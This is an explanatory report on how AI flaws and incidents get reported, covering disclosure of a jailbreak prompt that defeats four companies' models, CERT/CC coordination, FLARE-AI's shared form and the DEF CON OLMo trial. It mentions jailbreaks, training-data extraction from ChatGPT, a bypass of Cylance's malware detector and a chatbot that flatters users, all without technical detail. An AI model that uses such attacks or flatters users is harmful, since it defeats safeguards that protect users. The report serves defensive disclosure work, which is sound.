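Under a compromise, companies would have to report the worst incidents and could choose to report lesser ones and near misses, while the public could report harm that companies overlook or deny. The government could keep the sensitive details confidential and publish a summary.

California already has a limited version. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models, and the law encourages them to report those involving their other models. Members of the public can also submit reports, so the forum's owner in example C could tell the state what happened. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. Since its annual report covers incidents that it has reviewed, a report from the public could go unreviewed and be left out of even the total.

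Help Net Security describes three separate EU channels: a complaints tool for anyone who suspects a breach of the rules for AI systems under the AI Office's authority, an anonymous inbox for insiders, and a channel for companies that build on another company's model. The complaints tool requires users to identify themselves and doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. These channels are mainly for reporting suspected violations, so they are a poor substitute for incident reporting. The forum's owner, for example, may know exactly what the agents did but not know of any rule they broke.

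India is considering a more open reporting system. In January 2026, the office of its Principal Scientific Advisor proposed a national database of AI safety failures, biased outcomes, security breaches and misuse. *Govt should consider national database for AI incidents* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the database would accept submissions from public bodies, private companies, researchers and civil society groups. The government would use the records to detect trends, direct audits and decide where regulation is needed.

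This design could fill some of the gaps in both the laws and the registries. The researcher in example A could submit the prompt, and a local organisation could report a biased system that no English-language newspaper had covered. The proposal also calls for a classification of risks specific to India. That would help Indian regulators, but it could make the records harder to compare with other countries' records unless the database also used the OECD's criteria.

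Voluntary submissions probably won't bring in the failures that companies most want to hide. Agarwal, who works in India's telecommunications department, and Nene propose making companies in the telecommunications sector report high-risk AI failures to an existing government body. Mandatory reports could work alongside voluntary ones, since a telephone company would have to report a failure that its customers had noticed only as a bad connection. Both ideas are still proposals.

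## Why is it hard to get one report to every company affected?

No reporting law covers example A, the prompt that defeats the safeguards of four companies' models, because it has hurt nobody yet. Whether all four companies hear about it depends on the researcher who found it. More companies may also be affected, since the researcher knows only about the models they tested.

A flaw can affect several companies because different developers' models resemble each other. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. Companies also build products on other companies' models and can inherit their flaws. The public often doesn't know which model a product uses, so nobody has a complete list of the companies to warn. Some products may be safe because their makers have added filters, but a researcher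 reporting the flaw can't tell which ones without testing them.

People who find a flaw in one system often report it to only one vendor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says they usually aren't checking whether other vendors share the weakness.

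### Seven forms for one flaw

A conscientious researcher who wanted to tell every plausible recipient in Longpre and colleagues' survey could end up with seven forms to fill in.

| Recipient | Required fields | Difficulty with example A |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | Covers only Anthropic's systems |
| Google (AI bug bounty) | 8–9 | Covers only Google's systems, and three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines |
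| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | Covers only OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI has other channels for safety problems |
| CERT/CC | 13 | Accepts vulnerabilities, and may decide that a defeated safeguard isn't one |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | Accepts incidents in systems in use, and nobody has used the prompt against one |
| AVID | 6 | Publishes its reports, so it should wait until the companies have repaired their models |
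| AIID | 7 | Works from public documents, and none exist yet |
| **Total** | **58–59** | |

If the researcher also completed the optional fields, the total would be between 134 and 159.

The researcher would type less than these totals suggest, because much of the information overlaps and can be copied from one form to the next. But the totals don't include the time it takes to find each form and work out whether it covers a defeated safeguard. They also don't include the fourth company, since the survey covers only three developers. That company may offer just an email address, as many do. Longpre and Appel consider email inadequate because it doesn't let a reporter stay anonymous and still take part in the repair.

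For now, the researcher could reasonably skip the last three organisations in the table. The three developers and CERT/CC would still require 30 or 31 fields, plus whatever the fourth company asks for. Longpre and colleagues think the repetition probably discourages reporting.

### Whom a researcher dares to tell

A researcher who reports example A to all four companies has to admit having tested all four models. A company's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a broad reading of those terms could cover the tests. Longpre and Appel therefore want companies to offer a *safe harbour*. This is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for researchers.

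A company can promise safe harbour only for its own systems. If two of the four affected companies offer it, the researcher can report the flaw to those two with little risk. The other two need the researcher's transcripts to fix the flaw, but the transcripts would also be evidence that the researcher had broken their terms. A cautious researcher might not tell them, even though their users face the same danger. US copyright law has some exemptions for research on protected systems, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) calls for policies that protect independent testers even when a company has no reporting programme.

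Anonymity gives the researcher some protection. Of the seven forms, those of Anthropic, CERT/CC and AIID accept anonymous reports. The researcher could report anonymously to CERT/CC and let it contact the companies, but CERT/CC might then have no way to ask follow-up questions.

Bug bounties can also restrict whom researchers tell about a flaw. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Both companies run bounties for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement and may not tell outsiders about a finding without the company's express consent. The researcher also can't see the criteria the company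 uses to grade reports.

There are good reasons to keep such findings from the public, but if the agreement also covers rival developers, a researcher who reports example A through one company's bounty needs that company's permission to warn the other three. The researcher should read the terms before deciding whom to tell first. Companies could solve this problem by agreeing in advance to let researchers report flaws to other affected developers and to coordinators such as CERT/CC.

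### Four companies under one embargo

Even if the researcher reaches everyone, the companies still have to agree on when to publish. In software security, 90 days is a standard wait before publication. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* describes how researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days. A deadline works well with one company because that company controls how quickly it fixes the flaw.

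In a hypothetical case, four companies (W, X, Y and Z) receive the prompt on the same day, and the researcher proposes a 90-day embargo.

- W adds a filter within a week.
- X has to retrain its model, which will take five months.
- Y decides that the behaviour isn't a flaw.
- Z repairs its model, but people who have already downloaded the old version continue to use it.

Publishing on day 90 would leave X's users exposed for about two months, but waiting for X would leave other developers who never received the report without a warning during that time. No date works for Z, because some downloaded copies may never be updated. Software vendors also repair flaws at different speeds, but the range is probably wider for AI, where a repair may mean retraining the model or changing its architecture.

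Any of the parties can also end the embargo early. W might publish a blog post about its new filter, or the researcher might lose patience with Y and post the prompt on social media, where many jailbreaks already appear. The attack would then be public before X had fixed it. Only CERT/CC and Google ask about public disclosure on their forms, so the other recipients might not find out immediately.

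Different confidentiality rules make it harder to agree on how to share a report. AVID publishes what it receives, MITRE shares data with a trusted group, and a bounty may require the researcher to keep the flaw secret. If CERT/CC wants to send the details to one affected company, it may learn that the researcher has already promised another to keep them secret.

The same flaw can also be counted several times. If the researcher tells the four companies and CERT/CC, and CERT/CC then contacts the same four, the companies receive a total of eight reports. If another researcher submits a slightly different version of the prompt in the same way, the total rises to sixteen. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a reporting system, and suggested software that compares the reports' meaning instead of looking for exact matches. Without a shared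 identifier, the four companies might still list the prompt as four separate flaws.

Duplicates add to a workload that is already hard to manage. About half of the participants at a July 2026 conference on AI and software vulnerabilities worked on receiving and validating reports. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) records that workloads had risen sharply and that separating useful findings from noise took more effort. Participants found the demands hard to sustain, and automation had helped only a little.

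Y's refusal is harder to deal with than a delay. Companies have different policies, so the same output can be a flaw in W's model and acceptable in Y's. Y may sincerely believe the output is acceptable, or it may want to avoid the cost of a repair. Experienced testers run into the same problem. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, finds that companies listen but dispute how serious a flaw is. The companies also set their own timetables and don't guarantee they will act.

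Finally, each company can close its own file after dealing with its own model, but nobody is responsible for checking all four. A repaired flaw can also return in a later version. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* recommends that a developer keep the evidence behind each accepted report and retest its model periodically. For a shared flaw, someone would have to do this for every affected model, even if some of the companies would prefer not to know the result.

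### Why developers keep reports to themselves

W could have saved the researcher some work by forwarding the report to X, Y and Z, but it has little reason to. Its staff would have to prepare the report and answer questions, and its competitors would benefit. W may also have paid the researcher for the finding, and forwarding it would reveal that W's own safeguards had failed.

A hypothetical example shows why companies can keep failing to share reports even when all of them would gain from sharing. Two developers each receive one report a month that also applies to the other. Passing on a report takes the sender 1 unit of effort and saves the recipient 5.

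| | The other developer shares | The other developer doesn't share |
|---|---|---|
| **You share** | You gain 4 | You lose 1 |
| **You don't share** | You gain 5 | You gain nothing |

Each developer gains 4 if both share their reports and nothing if neither does. But whatever the other does, each is better off by 1 if it keeps its own report private, so neither will share if both consider only the current month.

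Sharing becomes the better choice if a company that withholds reports stops receiving them, because withholding then saves 1 once but loses 4 in every later month. A membership agreement relies on this incentive, and the largest developers have one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

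Outsiders can't tell how well the agreement works. Longpre and colleagues found little sign that competitors share reports, so members either share very little or do it privately. Either way, a developer outside the Forum can't count on receiving anything, and the agreement gives researchers nowhere to send their reports.

The US government has also considered acting as an intermediary. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), modelled on the centres through which banks, hospitals and other organisations warn each other about cyberattacks. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* describes growing support for the idea and recommends adding AI vulnerabilities to the CVE system. According to Carnegie Mellon University, more recent federal initiatives call for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. A bill announced in Congress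 in June 2026 would give the government a central role in tracking AI flaws. It isn't clear whether any of these bodies is operating yet, so the researcher in example A shouldn't rely on one to pass on the report.

A legal duty could also change developers' incentives. For instance, a law could require developers to notify a coordinator when they confirm a flaw in their own model that probably affects other companies. The developer wouldn't have to identify those companies or share details with competitors itself. The main difficulty would be defining "probably", because a developer usually can't examine its competitors' models and may not want to test them.

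### How CERT/CC handles a shared flaw

CERT/CC already does much of this work for software. It is part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and doesn't compete with any of the companies it contacts. It handles cases through an online platform, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). The institute also has an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which accepts reports through CERT/CC's form, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

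For example A, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The researcher submits the prompt with the evidence from the four models.
2. Experts from CERT/CC and AISIRT review the report and decide whether it warrants coordination.
3. If it does, they look for other systems with the same weakness and arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and companies that have built the models into their products.
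4. CERT/CC can then publish a vulnerability note and issue a CVE identifier, so that users and companies it didn't contact can learn of the flaw.

The third step is the main advantage over writing to four companies separately, because CERT/CC may find affected companies the researcher doesn't know about.

Cases with several vendors are difficult enough that CERT has a formal protocol for them. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) sets it out, and Longpre and colleagues describe the protocol as a model of the states a case can be in. Such a model suits example A, where W may have finished its repair while Y is still questioning the report. A coordinator that recorded the case only as open or closed would lose that information.

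The method fits AI poorly in several places, starting with what counts as a vulnerability. The CVE programme counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if exploiting it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot that answers a question it should have refused may not have leaked any data, and its software may work normally. CERT/CC can still take on a case like this. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* describes a way past Cylance's malware detector, which used machine learning. CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but it never received a CVE identifier. A similar outcome for example A would warn the companies but leave other databases without a common name for the flaw.

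Reviewing the report would also take longer, because CERT/CC would have to run the prompt many times on models that could change during the tests. CERT/CC can help only if someone contacts it, and Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know about coordinators such as CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE.

### A coordination centre for AI

In March 2025, 34 authors, including Longpre and Appel, proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center designed for AI from the start. It would receive flaw reports in a standard format and send them to everyone who could help fix the flaw. Besides developers, this could include training data suppliers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay.

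The standard report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommend adding a measurement of how often the bad output occurs. In example A, this would be a success rate for each of the four models, which would help the centre decide which company to contact first.

The centre would also decide how long sensitive flaws stay unpublished and handle requests for extensions. X could ask for its five months, and someone with no stake in the outcome would weigh the delay against the risk to everyone else. This would be better than leaving the researcher to negotiate with four legal departments. The centre would also spare developers the work of forwarding reports.

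The centre would be weaker against a company like Y, because Longpre and Appel's outline doesn't give it the power to order a repair or to rule that a behaviour is a flaw. Its main leverage would be publication, which could hurt Y's users before it persuaded Y to act. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge in their later work on FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form. They add that a central body needs rules that keep the trust of competing companies. Developers could stop cooperating if they suspected the centre of favouring a rival when it granted extensions.

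### Who decides whether it is a flaw

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, 2024) addresses the dispute with Y by proposing that a company should not have the final decision about reports on its own model. Now, a researcher whose report a company rejects can only go public and hope that others agree.

Under this proposal, each developer publishes its model's *intent*, meaning what the model should do, and its *scope*, which includes known weaknesses the developer doesn't plan to fix. A reporter submits examples of behaviour that contradicts this documentation. The company first checks whether the examples support the claim, then whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the intent. If the company rejects the report at either stage, the reporter can appeal to independent adjudicators.

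The adjudicators can ask the company for evidence that the reporter isn't allowed to see. This evidence matters because a handful of bad answers may be typical of the model or the worst few in a million. If the company's private data showed that its model almost always refused, the adjudicators could reject the report without making the data public. If the data didn't show this, they could recognise the flaw despite the company's objection.

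The standard depends on what the developer has promised, so a developer could avoid adverse rulings by promising very little. The proposal partly addresses this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough people relied on it, even if the developer had never mentioned it, though someone would still have to decide how many people are enough.

In a trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports over two days. The organisers had deliberately put claims in the documentation that the model couldn't meet. They paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

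McGregor and colleagues, who helped to run the trial, compare judging each report to a small peer review. At a hypothetical two hours each, full reviews of 200 reports would have taken one person ten working weeks. The panel instead started with quick checks and returned most reports at that stage because the flaw wasn't significant. The most common reason for rejection was that a participant had shown only one example of a known kind of failure rather than a systematic problem.

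The panel also had to change its rules during the event. To keep participants from giving up, it introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for systematic flaws. People could produce jailbreaks in large numbers, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer found both the original standard and the later change frustrating, but after several discussions with the panel he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without such in-person help. This help would be hard to provide in an online programme that received reports from all over the world.

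The panel needed specialist knowledge to judge some reports, such as whether a chemical formula was dangerous or whether legal advice was wrong, and it was fortunate to have legal experts. Most participants were hackers with similar interests, so their reports covered a fairly narrow range of subjects. Reports from doctors, teachers and benefit claimants would require many more kinds of expertise.

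The trial also exposed a weakness in measuring flaws against documentation. OLMo's documentation implied that it was suitable for giving legal advice, but one participant showed that some of the advice it readily gave was false. The organisers responded by changing the documentation to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to reduce harm among responsible users, but it can help only those who read the documentation. A commercial developer could also close a report by changing the documentation without changing how its chatbot answers.

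The trial is better evidence about what it takes to judge reports than about independent adjudication. The original plan included an independent panel to settle disputes, but according to McGregor and colleagues, the judges came from the Allen Institute and its partner in OLMo's safety programme, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases. The trial also involved only one developer, so nobody had to coordinate an embargo or reconcile different policies. In example A, a panel would have to judge the same prompt against four companies' documentation, and it could correctly find a flaw in some of the models but not others.

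## Can a single shared form solve the problem?

FLARE-AI is meant to connect existing reporting systems through one shared form, without replacing them. Anyone can use its website to describe a flaw or incident in any company's general-purpose AI system, then send the same report to every organisation that needs it. Longpre and colleagues built it after surveying existing forms, and released it as a free, open-source demonstration on July 1, 2026.

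A shared form could save reporters a lot of work. The researcher in example A, whose prompt defeats four companies' models, would have to fill in 58 or 59 required fields across seven forms, whereas FLARE-AI has six. MIT suggests that without a shared form, reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. But recipients also have to accept the report and be able to use it.

### Example B, step by step

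FLARE-AI's form has eight steps. The person in example B, who followed a chatbot's harmful advice, would start with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which of four types of report the person files. Longpre and colleagues name the types, which most naturally fit the answers like this:

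| | Harm has happened | No harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone could misuse the flaw** | Security incident | Vulnerability (example A) |
| **Misuse isn't a concern** | Real-world incident (example B) | Hazard |

The question about bad intent is hard to answer because a malicious person could find a use for almost any flaw. If the person in example B answered yes, the form would add questions about attackers, although nobody had attacked anything. The person could leave the optional questions blank and choose "unknown" for some of the others.

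Next, the person names the chatbot and can leave contact details. They describe what happened and pick a kind of harm from categories based on AIAAIC's taxonomy, and the form then shows narrower choices. According to the paper's appendix, a report must include a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and a timestamp. Since contact details are optional, the identifier presumably doesn't have to be a name.

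Optional questions bring the total to between 17 and 30 fields, depending on the case. In example B, the most useful optional field is probably the conversation's identifier, which would let the developer find the logs. Other fields record the reporter's country and whether the flaw is already public. Severity has two ratings, one for individuals and one for society, because academics pointed out that a chatbot that flatters its users might do little harm to one person but a lot across millions.

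In the last step, the person downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. FLARE-AI preselects likely recipients, and the person can change the selection before sending anything. In example B, it would select the chatbot's developer and the incident databases, since harm has already occurred. In the full design, FLARE-AI then delivers the report by email or through an API, a direct connection to the recipient's software.

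### Reports of child sexual abuse material

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, FLARE-AI stops the report and shows which authorities to contact. This protects the reporter, because sending the evidence to a developer could be a crime. Some people will miss or misunderstand the question, so the same guidance appears if they later select a related category, such as sexualisation or harms to children.

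Child-safety organisations had suggested that reporters send the prompts and images to an authority, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, and send FLARE-AI a separate report that named the model but contained none of the material. Longpre and colleagues chose to block these reports entirely. This is safer for reporters, but the developer gets no warning through FLARE-AI and has to rely on the authority or the reporter to contact it.

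### One report in several formats

FLARE-AI saves each report in a format that software can read. In the simpler version, JSON, each piece of information has a label, such as "severity". But one organisation may use "severity" for the harm to a person and another for the damage to a computer system. The richer version, JSON-LD ("LD" stands for "linked data"), links labels to published definitions so that recipients' software can identify which meaning applies. FLARE-AI takes general terms, such as "author", from Schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites share, and defines its own terms for AI.

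In *JSON-LD 1.2 and Beyond*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues call JSON-LD the dominant format for structured data on the web, but note that it has no built-in way to express a prediction's confidence or a model's origin. FLARE-AI's own vocabulary therefore has to cover much of what matters in an AI report, such as how often the prompt in example A works.

The labels also depend on what the reporter enters. In the paper's sample report, a researcher describes extracting parts of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but the field for the affected system lists only GPT-3.5-Turbo. A human reader would notice the omission, but a program that sorted reports by that field would not file this one under ada or babbage.

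Recipients use different categories, so FLARE-AI also converts reports into their formats. Longpre and colleagues write that conversion preserves the meaning, but it can do so only if the recipient's format has a place for the information. A vulnerability report may have no field for harm, so the injury in example B would be lost. For AVID, FLARE-AI sorts reports under security, ethics and performance, which are much broader than the categories the person reporting chose from, so someone who received only the converted version couldn't work out the original choice. The JSON-LD file includes the full original report, so recipients can recover these details if they keep the file and read it.

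Conversion can't supply missing answers either. CERT/CC's form has 13 required fields, so its staff will probably have questions about a report with only the minimum six answers. The AI Incident Database (AIID) works from published sources, and the person in example B may have none if no newspaper has covered the case. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to write back for more information.

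### Which connections work

At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports directly to only "a few organizations", according to MIT. Carnegie Mellon University names one such connection, to CERT/CC's VINCE platform. For other organizations, FLARE-AI gave the reporter a list of suitable recipients and a file to send them.

Other connections have only been promised. The paper names MITRE, AIID, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the organisations that helped with the design. It states that several partners have committed to connecting their systems, but doesn't specify how far each has got. The person in example B should therefore download the report and check whether the chatbot's developer accepts reports from FLARE-AI. If it doesn't, they can send the file themselves or use the developer's own form. FLARE-AI's website has a guide to 15 reporting systems.

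### What FLARE-AI gives up by storing nothing

*You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a website that compiles users' reports of service failures. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. A reporter can create and download a report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.

This protects reporters because FLARE-AI would have no list to give a company that wanted to know who had been testing its models. Attackers also couldn't steal every unrepaired flaw by breaking into one server. The recipients still keep copies, though. If the researcher in example A sends the prompt to eight organisations, an attacker could look for it in eight places, some of which may be ordinary email inboxes.

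FLARE-AI has no shared store of reports, so it can't compare a new report with earlier ones, and each recipient has to check for duplicates itself. If ten researchers send versions of the same prompt to eight organisations, the organisations receive 80 reports in total, and each has to work out that its ten describe one flaw. Security researchers suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, but the paper's summary of design changes doesn't include it.

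Bug-bounty platforms can use their stored reports to detect duplicates. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes a new tool from Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency software, that can flag a duplicate before a researcher submits it. Platforms need such tools because AI has made reports much easier to write. HackenProof, a competitor, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times the number in December 2025.

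Too many reports can also block the serious ones. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, Apple limited how many reports each researcher could submit after poor AI-generated ones clogged its review process. An Italian company, Bynario, then found a flaw that could give attackers full control of a Mac, but couldn't report it because it had reached its limit. Apple later contacted the company. AI developers might impose similar limits if FLARE-AI made it easy to send weak reports to dozens of recipients at once. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence PBC, told Knight that managing large numbers of minor reports was a serious challenge for such systems.

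Cases are also hard to follow from one recipient to the next. The sample report has a unique identifier, so two recipients could recognise copies of it, but a second researcher's report of the same flaw would have a different one. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes an earlier proposal, by many of the same people, that would have let reporters track whether and how developers dealt with a flaw. FLARE-AI's technical plans include status updates for reporters and coordinators, and a way for recipients to search for and retrieve reports.

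Those features would require somebody to store records. FLARE-AI might keep only the reports that people chose to send, but Longpre and colleagues write that it doesn't store reports centrally, and they don't mention that exception. They also don't explain how the two parts of the design fit together. Until they do, the person in example B should expect to have to ask each recipient what happened.

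Patterns across companies would be easy to miss as well. Suppose similar advice from five companies' chatbots hurts 50 people, and each company sees only the ten reports it receives. An incident database that received all 50 could reveal the pattern, and FLARE-AI makes this more likely by selecting such databases in advance. But some people will deselect them, and under the technical plans the databases would receive only the public information, while developers would receive the full technical details.

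A small shared index could help without holding the most dangerous material. It might record each report's identifier, date, affected model and recipients, but not the prompt. This would make cases easier to follow and show when many reports were coming in about one model. It wouldn't show whether those reports described the same flaw, and anyone who broke into the index could learn which models were worth attacking.

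### A central database or a staffed coordinator

The most developed plan for a central database is a bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). Three members of the House of Representatives introduced it on June 18. It would direct NIST, the U.S. standards institute, to run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws.

A revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), followed two days later. It would require a national database of AI flaws, either as a new database or as an addition to an existing one. NIST, a university or a research institution could run it. The amendment's definition of a flaw is almost word for word the one in the FLARE-AI paper. Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, which probably explains the similarity.

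The database would suit example A better than example B, because for incidents the revised text only directs NIST to bring people together to consider whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. The text also leaves open when flaws should become public, which is one of the hardest questions for a central database. Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* describes a programme through which AI developers would disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. The revised text would also have NIST study ways for academics and non-profit organisations to share information. This matters for example A because the researcher who found the flaw doesn't work for any of the four companies.

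CERT/CC offers a different solution because its staff can investigate reports as well as store them. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes a related service that the US government recently added, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle run by the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War. Gold Eagle checks reports of software vulnerabilities that AI helped to find, removes duplicates and discloses the vulnerabilities through VINCE. Given that focus, neither example clearly belongs there.

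| | FLARE-AI without storage | Central database | Staffed coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicates | Each recipient checks its own reports | Software can compare every report in the database | Staff can compare reports with their own cases |
| Following a case | The reporter asks each recipient | Possible if recipients update the record | Staff contact the companies and record their progress |
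| Finding patterns | Each recipient sees only the copies it received | Possible across all submitted reports | Possible across the cases that staff accept |
| Risk of a leak | Many separate copies | One large target | A target that holds fewer cases |
| Main constraint | Recipients have to connect their systems | Somebody has to set the rules for access and publication | Staff have limited time |

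These designs can work together, and FLARE-AI is probably most useful as a way to send reports to the other two. If the researcher in example A sends the report to CERT/CC, its staff can look for duplicates, find other affected companies and follow the repair, so FLARE-AI doesn't need to. The person in example B has no equivalent place to send a report, because CERT/CC deals with vulnerabilities and an incident registry records events without managing repairs. The lack of a shared store therefore matters more for this kind of harm than for security flaws.

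### Evidence from prototypes

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The largest groups were academics (14 people) and AI developers (nine). The team demonstrated early versions of the form and asked what it should contain, which questions should be compulsory and how recipients wanted to receive reports. Security researchers also used the prototypes to report real flaws they had already found.

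These sessions improved the form. Coordinators thought "real-world incident" was ambiguous, so the form now has a plainer question about whether harm has already occurred. The heading "Policy violations" seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong, so the team changed it to "Potential policy violations". Other participants asked for definitions of technical terms and for space to explain uploaded files.

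But the form has been tested least with people like the one in example B. The paper's list of participants has no category for ordinary users or people harmed by AI, and the sessions in which people filed reports were for security researchers and other expert testers. Some academics couldn't tell whether the form was for experts or the general public. The team decided to serve both, with plain labels and optional technical questions. This design is reasonable, but someone who has just been injured may still find the form difficult.

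There is also no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or more repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave those measurements to future research. They state in their appendix that showing people only the relevant questions reduces the number who give up, but they give no figures. FLARE-AI's developers don't appear to have published how many people have used it since the launch. They could count reports without keeping the contents, and the number that reached a recipient would be a useful first measure. A better test would be to send AI developers reports of comparable flaws through FLARE-AI and through the companies' own forms, then compare how soon they could reproduce the flaws.

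Longpre and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe, so the form may suit reporters and recipients elsewhere less well. Large developers can more easily afford to connect their systems to FLARE-AI than small ones. Receiving reports by email should help small developers, but a company with three employees could still struggle to read them all.

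FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. If the chatbot in example B ran on one of the largest models and the injury was serious, the developer would still have to file its own report. The FLARE-AI report could affect when that report is due, because the deadline under the EU's code of practice runs from when the company becomes aware of an incident, and the person's report might be how it first found out.

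## Have the registries made AI systems safer?

Nobody has shown that the registries have made AI systems safer, but hardly anyone has studied the question. The AI Incident Database (AIID) project claims only that people who look up past failures "may avoid making similar mistakes in the future".

Four things have to happen for a record to prevent harm. Suppose a company is building a chatbot to answer questions about medicines, and AIID has a record of example B, in which a person is harmed after following a chatbot's advice.

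1. Someone at the company reads the record.
2. They recognise that their own chatbot could fail in the same way.
3. The company changes something, for example by sending questions about doses to a pharmacist.
4. The change works, and the company's chatbot doesn't cause that harm.

There is some evidence for the first two steps, very little for the third and none for the fourth.

### Who reads the records

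Researchers are the registries' best-documented readers. AIAAIC's newsletter lists academic papers that cite its repository, including one that draws on it extensively to study how companies communicate after an AI failure. When Trustible announced its sponsorship of AIID, it named central banks and intergovernmental organisations among the registry's users but didn't say how they used the records. The use-case sections for AIID and the AIAAIC repository in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools are empty, but this is weak evidence of disuse because few people fill in such sections.

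Product teams may not look for incident records. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who built AI prototypes by writing prompts. The six who had no expertise in responsible AI typically didn't think about possible harms while they worked. Someone would have to bring the records to people like them.

### Recognising the same risk

When someone writes a prompt for a new application, the tool Farsight shows them news articles from the AIID about similar systems, along with possible uses and harms that a language model has suggested.

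Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 people in three groups of 14. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an AI email summariser might cause. They then examined a different application, with one group using Farsight, another a simpler version of it, and the third a written guide. Finally, everyone listed the possible harms of an article summariser without help. Compared with their first lists, people who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average, those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and those who had used the written guide listed slightly fewer.

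The harms on the later lists were no more likely or severe, on average, than those on the first. But the researchers who rated the harms barely agreed (agreement scores of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is chance), so they could easily have missed an improvement.

The incident records may have contributed little to the longer lists, because both versions of the tool also showed harms generated by the language model. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the other features. Some found the articles irrelevant, and others didn't want to spend time reading them. Some people working on a toxic comment detector immediately saw how an article in the panel about bias in sentiment detection software related to their work, but others missed the connection.

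### Company risk reviews

Trustible is trying to make the matches more relevant. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) explains why searching by model name works badly. The company with the medicine chatbot would see every incident that involved its underlying model, most of them about unrelated uses. It would miss example B if the chatbot in that example ran on a different model.

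Trustible therefore compares what the systems are for. A language model reads each incident and writes a short statement of the system's purpose, as someone might have written it before launch. It does the same for each AI use a customer has listed. Software then converts the statements into numbers, with similar meanings close together, and finds the incidents closest to each use. A record of one coding assistant that reproduced unlicensed code could thus reach a company with a different coding assistant.

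The approach is sensible, but the language model may misstate a system's purpose, and customers often keep some relevant information confidential. Kornilova and colleagues also warn that a product with no matching incident isn't necessarily safe. They give no figures on how many matches are useful or how often a match led a customer to change something. Kornilova works for Trustible, though AIID says the company didn't pay for the article.

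Records may also help a safety team get funding. In Trustible's announcement, McGregor says they help answer the question "why spend money on AI governance?" A real injury is probably more persuasive in a budget meeting than a hypothetical one, but the announcement gives no example of a company that spent more as a result.

### The Agent Incident Registry

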